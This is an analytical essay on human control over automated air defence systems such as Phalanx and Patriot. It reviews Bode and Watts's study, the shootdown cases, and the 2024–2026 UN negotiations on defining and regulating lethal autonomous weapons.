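Bode and Watts's 2021 study draws on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems, which at least sixty states have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons such as Phalanx, eleven, such as Patriot, defend a wider area, and six mainly stop ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts chose systems from the leading producers, with designs dating from the 1970s onwards. They deliberately included Phalanx and Iron Dome, which campaigners had called unproblematic. They also included three types involved in shooting down airliners: Aegis, Tor and Buk, the Russian-made system that brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17.

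For each system they gathered what manufacturers, defence ministries, think tanks and the press had published about its history, users, upgrades and automatic functions. As rough measures of how much had been automated, they used the time from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode and the number of targets the system could handle at once.

Designers had mostly automated air defence tasks through successive upgrades. Several close-in weapons, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir, reportedly respond in about six seconds. Russia's longer-range S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. People involved in designing an Indian ballistic missile defence said it might need a person only to abort an interception.

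Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target in six seconds. They call human control "meaningless" in two senses. In some engagements the operator has too little time and understanding to affect the outcome, and the operator's role has shrunk over the decades.

### Norms that nobody negotiated

Bode and Watts use "norm" to mean a shared understanding of what is appropriate, which need not be law. Diplomats try to create norms through deliberation. Someone proposes a rule, others object, and the result is a text that outsiders can read and criticise.

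Practice can create norms too. Engineers design a console, armies buy it and train crews on it, other states order the same model, and after thirty years the arrangement seems normal although nobody has had to justify it. Bode and Watts think this is how a brief chance to veto, given to a person who mostly watches, came to count as sufficient control. They fear that this norm will undercut any treaty, because a government could sign a promise of human control and interpret it as whatever its missile crews already do.

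A British example shows how this might happen. In 2014 a government spokesman told the House of Lords that a human authorised every weapon release in British operations, including those by Phalanx. Yet the defence ministry's doctrine describes Phalanx destroying incoming rockets in self-defence within "very limited parameters", and Bode and Watts cite this as an example of automatic mode. Both statements can be true if British crews never used that mode, or if the spokesman counted switching it on as authorising every shot that followed. In the second case, he was using "authorise" in a much weaker sense.

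The norm is partly explicit, however. Horowitz and Scharre openly based their definition of control on weapons already in use, and the Pentagon published its exemption for supervised air defences in a directive, where people can read and dispute it. The harder cases are governments that declare a high standard but do not reveal how their crews operate.

### Growing automation or lost control

The catalogue is good evidence that automation has grown, but weaker evidence that people have lost control. Bode and Watts support a treaty and published their study with a campaigning group, Drone Wars UK, but they acknowledge the study's limits. They describe their entries as indicative because rules of engagement are mostly secret, companies may exaggerate what their products can do, and crews may never use some of the automatic functions.

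A list of an air defence system's functions can be misleading because it does not show whether crews are allowed to use them. A list compiled in 1985 would have included Patriot's automatic mode, although the U.S. Army was then telling crews not to use it. After 1991, the Army became more willing to use that mode.

Response time is also an ambiguous measure of human control unless the system's mode is known. In the earlier example of a supersonic missile, the system took ten seconds to process the track, which left the operator seven to approve the shot. If the system needed only six, the operator would have 11. A faster system therefore gives the operator more time in manual mode but less in automatic mode, where the operator would have six seconds to stop the shot instead of ten.

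Showing a decline also requires knowing how good control was before. Bode and Watts say that naval gunners in the Second World War retained meaningful control. Those gunners chose their own targets, but their greater involvement in each shot did not give them a better grasp of what was in the sky, and they often chose badly. On one night in July 1943, Allied gunners off Sicily shot down 23 of their own transport aircraft.

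The case studies cover five shootdowns between 1988 and 2020. Bode and Watts selected them because things had gone wrong and investigators had published details, so they cannot be used to estimate how often supervision fails. Three happened in the first half of that period and two in the second, too few to reveal a trend. The cases also differ in kind, since a computer's false label misled the Patriot crews of 2003 but not the crew of the Vincennes.

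Five cases are enough to show that a qualified person can sit at the console, with the formal power to stop a shot, and still have little real control over it. Bode and Watts often claim no more than this, writing of "specific targeting decisions". The broader claim that such limited control has become the accepted norm is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. After the 2003 shootdowns, the U.S. Air Force took the firing decision away from Patriot batteries, and the Army began teaching crews to question the computer. Bode and Watts regard such changes as tactical because they did not lead anyone to reconsider adding more automation.

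Armed forces hold better evidence. To show whether the role of crews has shrunk, they could use their records of how long crews spend in each mode, how often crews overrule the system and how often they are right to do so. Bode and Watts ask states to open these practices to scrutiny, and this recommendation is sound even if their account of the trend is wrong.

### Are defensive weapons a special case?

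Some of the strongest support for existing air defences has come from people who want a treaty. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to "function within the bounds of meaningful human control". Its reasons were that these systems work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, that they attack munitions instead of people, and that a person can override them.

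Urgency is a further reason, because a ship's crew under missile attack has less choice about when to fire than someone who sends out a weapon to search for vehicles. If governments state that reason publicly, they can accept automatic fire by Phalanx without having to accept it from a weapon that searches for vehicles. The precedent is more dangerous when they give no reason, because others can cite the practice without its justification.

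Bode and Watts reply that people have assumed these limits work without examining how crews and machines behave within them. Patriot is their best example because it also fires at crewed aircraft in shared airspace. The word "defensive" is therefore too broad. An exception would be easier to justify if it applied to a particular use, such as automatic fire at missiles while the surrounding airspace is closed, rather than to every weapon its owner calls defensive.

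They want international law to require that operators understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation, and can scrutinise the machine's decisions. They also give control at the moment of firing priority over limits set beforehand. That priority suits a Patriot crew with a minute to examine one track much better than an operator facing thirty drones, for whom limits set beforehand may protect friendly aircraft better.

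### The definition agreed in September 2026

From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked on what such law might contain. Its mandate, read out in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" after each round. The group adopted the final version, which is not a treaty, on 4 September 2026.

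The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set its target parameters beforehand, or if people can use it merely to destroy objects.

Some delegations later wanted the definition to depend on what a weapon was designed for. This could have let a state argue that the text did not cover an air defence because its purpose was to protect people. The group did not accept the idea. Hours before the adoption, the chair stated for the record at the United Nations meeting that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or primary function.

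Patriot in automatic mode meets that definition. On the chair's reading, a battery in semi-automatic mode probably meets it too, because the crew could make it fully automatic by changing a setting. The US directive treats weapons with both modes similarly.

Phalanx also appears to qualify, because it selects which objects to treat as targets, which is the function the definition covers. This holds even though Phalanx does not identify objects in the military sense, which would mean checking whose aircraft or missile it has found. South Korea suggested adding a reference to lethal force, but that would probably not exclude Phalanx, because a gun meant for missiles can also kill people, as Phalanx did on the USS Iwo Jima in 1989.

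One important exclusion covers attacks on a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for instance by picking out a particular formation. A category from which the machine selects targets does not qualify. "Any incoming anti-ship missile" is such a category, so the exclusion does not cover Phalanx in its usual automatic role.

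Patriot could come closer to qualifying for the exclusion. Suppose another radar reports six ballistic missiles and the battery commander orders automatic fire at those six. The commander has determined a specific group of targets. But automatic mode engages any eligible track that joins the queue, so it might also fire at a seventh track that turned out to be a friendly jet. The exclusion should apply only if the crew can confine the system to the six missiles.

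Several states worried about how long such a choice stays valid. In the debate the United Nations transcribed, Ireland warned that an operator's assessment of a target group becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it ranges. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack.

The draft would not ban Patriot or Phalanx. It prohibits weapons that nobody can use in compliance with the law of war, and regulates the others. The definition is provisional. The December draft allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later, so a government could still try to have air defences excluded.

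### What operators and commanders would have to do

The central standard in the December draft was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels", it allows the human role to vary with the situation. When the chair presented the adopted text, he described the requirement simply as control and human judgment, which may have been shorthand. The word "meaningful" was already missing from the December draft. According to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), a side event at the September session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

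The December draft listed measures states should take to put the standard into effect. Negotiators changed some of the wording before September, but the chair said the final text still specifies how people exercise control. The right-hand column shows how the December measures apply to the two American weapons.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What it would mean for Patriot in automatic mode and for Phalanx |
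|---|---|
| A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command | Someone decides that automatic fire is lawful in this airspace; nobody has to judge each shot |
| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Patriot's crew uses automatic mode for a set period against a stated threat; Phalanx's crew sets speeds and safe arcs of fire |
| The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters | Both probably comply, because people enter the settings |
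| People can deactivate the system in time | The crew can hold fire, though hardly during a short Phalanx burst |
| Training covers capabilities and limitations, and states act against automation bias | Crews learn which objects the system misclassifies and practise rejecting wrong recommendations |

Limiting the number of engagements is harder for a defender than for an attacker. If a commander permits ten automatic engagements and 12 missiles arrive, somebody has to renew the permission during the attack. A limit on duration would interfere less with the defence.

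Like Directive 3000.09, the December measures do not set a minimum time for a decision or require a second source of information. The requirement that crews learn the system's weaknesses would have helped most with the mistakes of 2003, but it is among the provisions that negotiators softened. The December draft asked states to ensure that the people responsible understood the weapon's capabilities and limitations. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair said that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would ask only that these things "can be understood". The Patriot software's criteria for a missile would have met that standard, because the crew that shot down the Tornado could have understood them, although no one had explained them.

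Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text also dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Dropping design and development matters a great deal for air defences, because design choices made years earlier caused the Tornado's descent to look like a missile attack to the crew. The text still includes legal reviews of weapons, which could catch such a fault if the reviewers tested the software against friendly traffic.

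The standard also has a narrow aim, which is compliance with the law of war, whose rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions protect civilians. Shooting down one's own pilots by mistake does not ordinarily break those rules. The standard therefore bears directly on the two airliners, but much less on the Tornado, White's F/A-18 or the jets that the Gettysburg fired at. The December draft covered such cases in a separate paragraph, which recommended clear displays, guidance and training to reduce "unintended engagements". The duty to investigate applied only to incidents that might have broken the law.

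### Where the parties stand

The ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the September definition as broad as it was in the draft. It also wants any binding treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to limit all others to attacking "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves. A missile qualifies, so Phalanx could continue to defend ships. A crewed fighter also qualifies, but it is unclear whether firing at it automatically would count as targeting the pilot. A shop-bought drone carrying a grenade might be military only because of how someone is using it, so drone defences could have difficulty complying with the rule unless its drafters addressed this.

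In August, the coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They mainly wanted to avoid loopholes in the definition. New Zealand, for example, said that an exclusion should not exempt a weapon from other relevant safeguards. Under this approach, states could still use Phalanx but would have to answer for how they use it.

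The United States preferred voluntary norms. In September its delegate said the text already covered prohibitions and regulation adequately, and asked mainly for changes to passages that might misstate existing law. Human Rights Watch partly blames the United States and Russia for weakening provisions that most states supported. The United States had argued since 2018 that, in air defence, preset limits can be a better form of human judgement than approval of each shot.

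Russia sees no need for new restrictions. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, its delegate called human control important but said that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. Bode and Watts's argument is strongest against this position, because if every state defines control for itself, whatever its missile crews do becomes the definition, and other governments have no agreed standard for criticising what the crews do.

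Türkiye made the most specific reservation relevant to defensive weapons. Before the adoption, its delegate put on record that the text did not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person had already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". In Türkiye's view, the text also did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. A Phalanx that an officer has switched to automatic fits this description. Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

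Israel, which developed Iron Dome, abstained along with Türkiye in 2023 when a UN General Assembly committee voted on its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Few states have more to lose from a rule requiring human approval for each shot, though the abstention does not show how Israel would want a treaty to treat its own defences.

### Two more years

The CCW's parties met for their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a new count of supporting states. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) more cautiously describes the 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating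 one.

Under the consensus rule, even a large majority was not enough to secure a treaty mandate. The talks ended just before five in the morning on 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Jurist names the United States as another opponent of the mandate.

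The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. This goes further than the previous mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. States will decide at the end of the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots objected that the decision would delay a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people.

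Both assessments are reasonable. The group can now draft provisions, but any of the 128 parties can block a sentence that its own air defence crews could not comply with. Negotiators may be tempted to win such a state's agreement by exempting defensive weapons altogether. Rules meant to govern automatic fire would then not cover the systems with the longest record of it, and of mistakes.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one without the objectors, as states did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could adopt stricter wording, but it would bind only the states that joined. The United States, which makes Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx, and Russia, which makes the Tor and the S-400, have joined neither of the earlier treaties.
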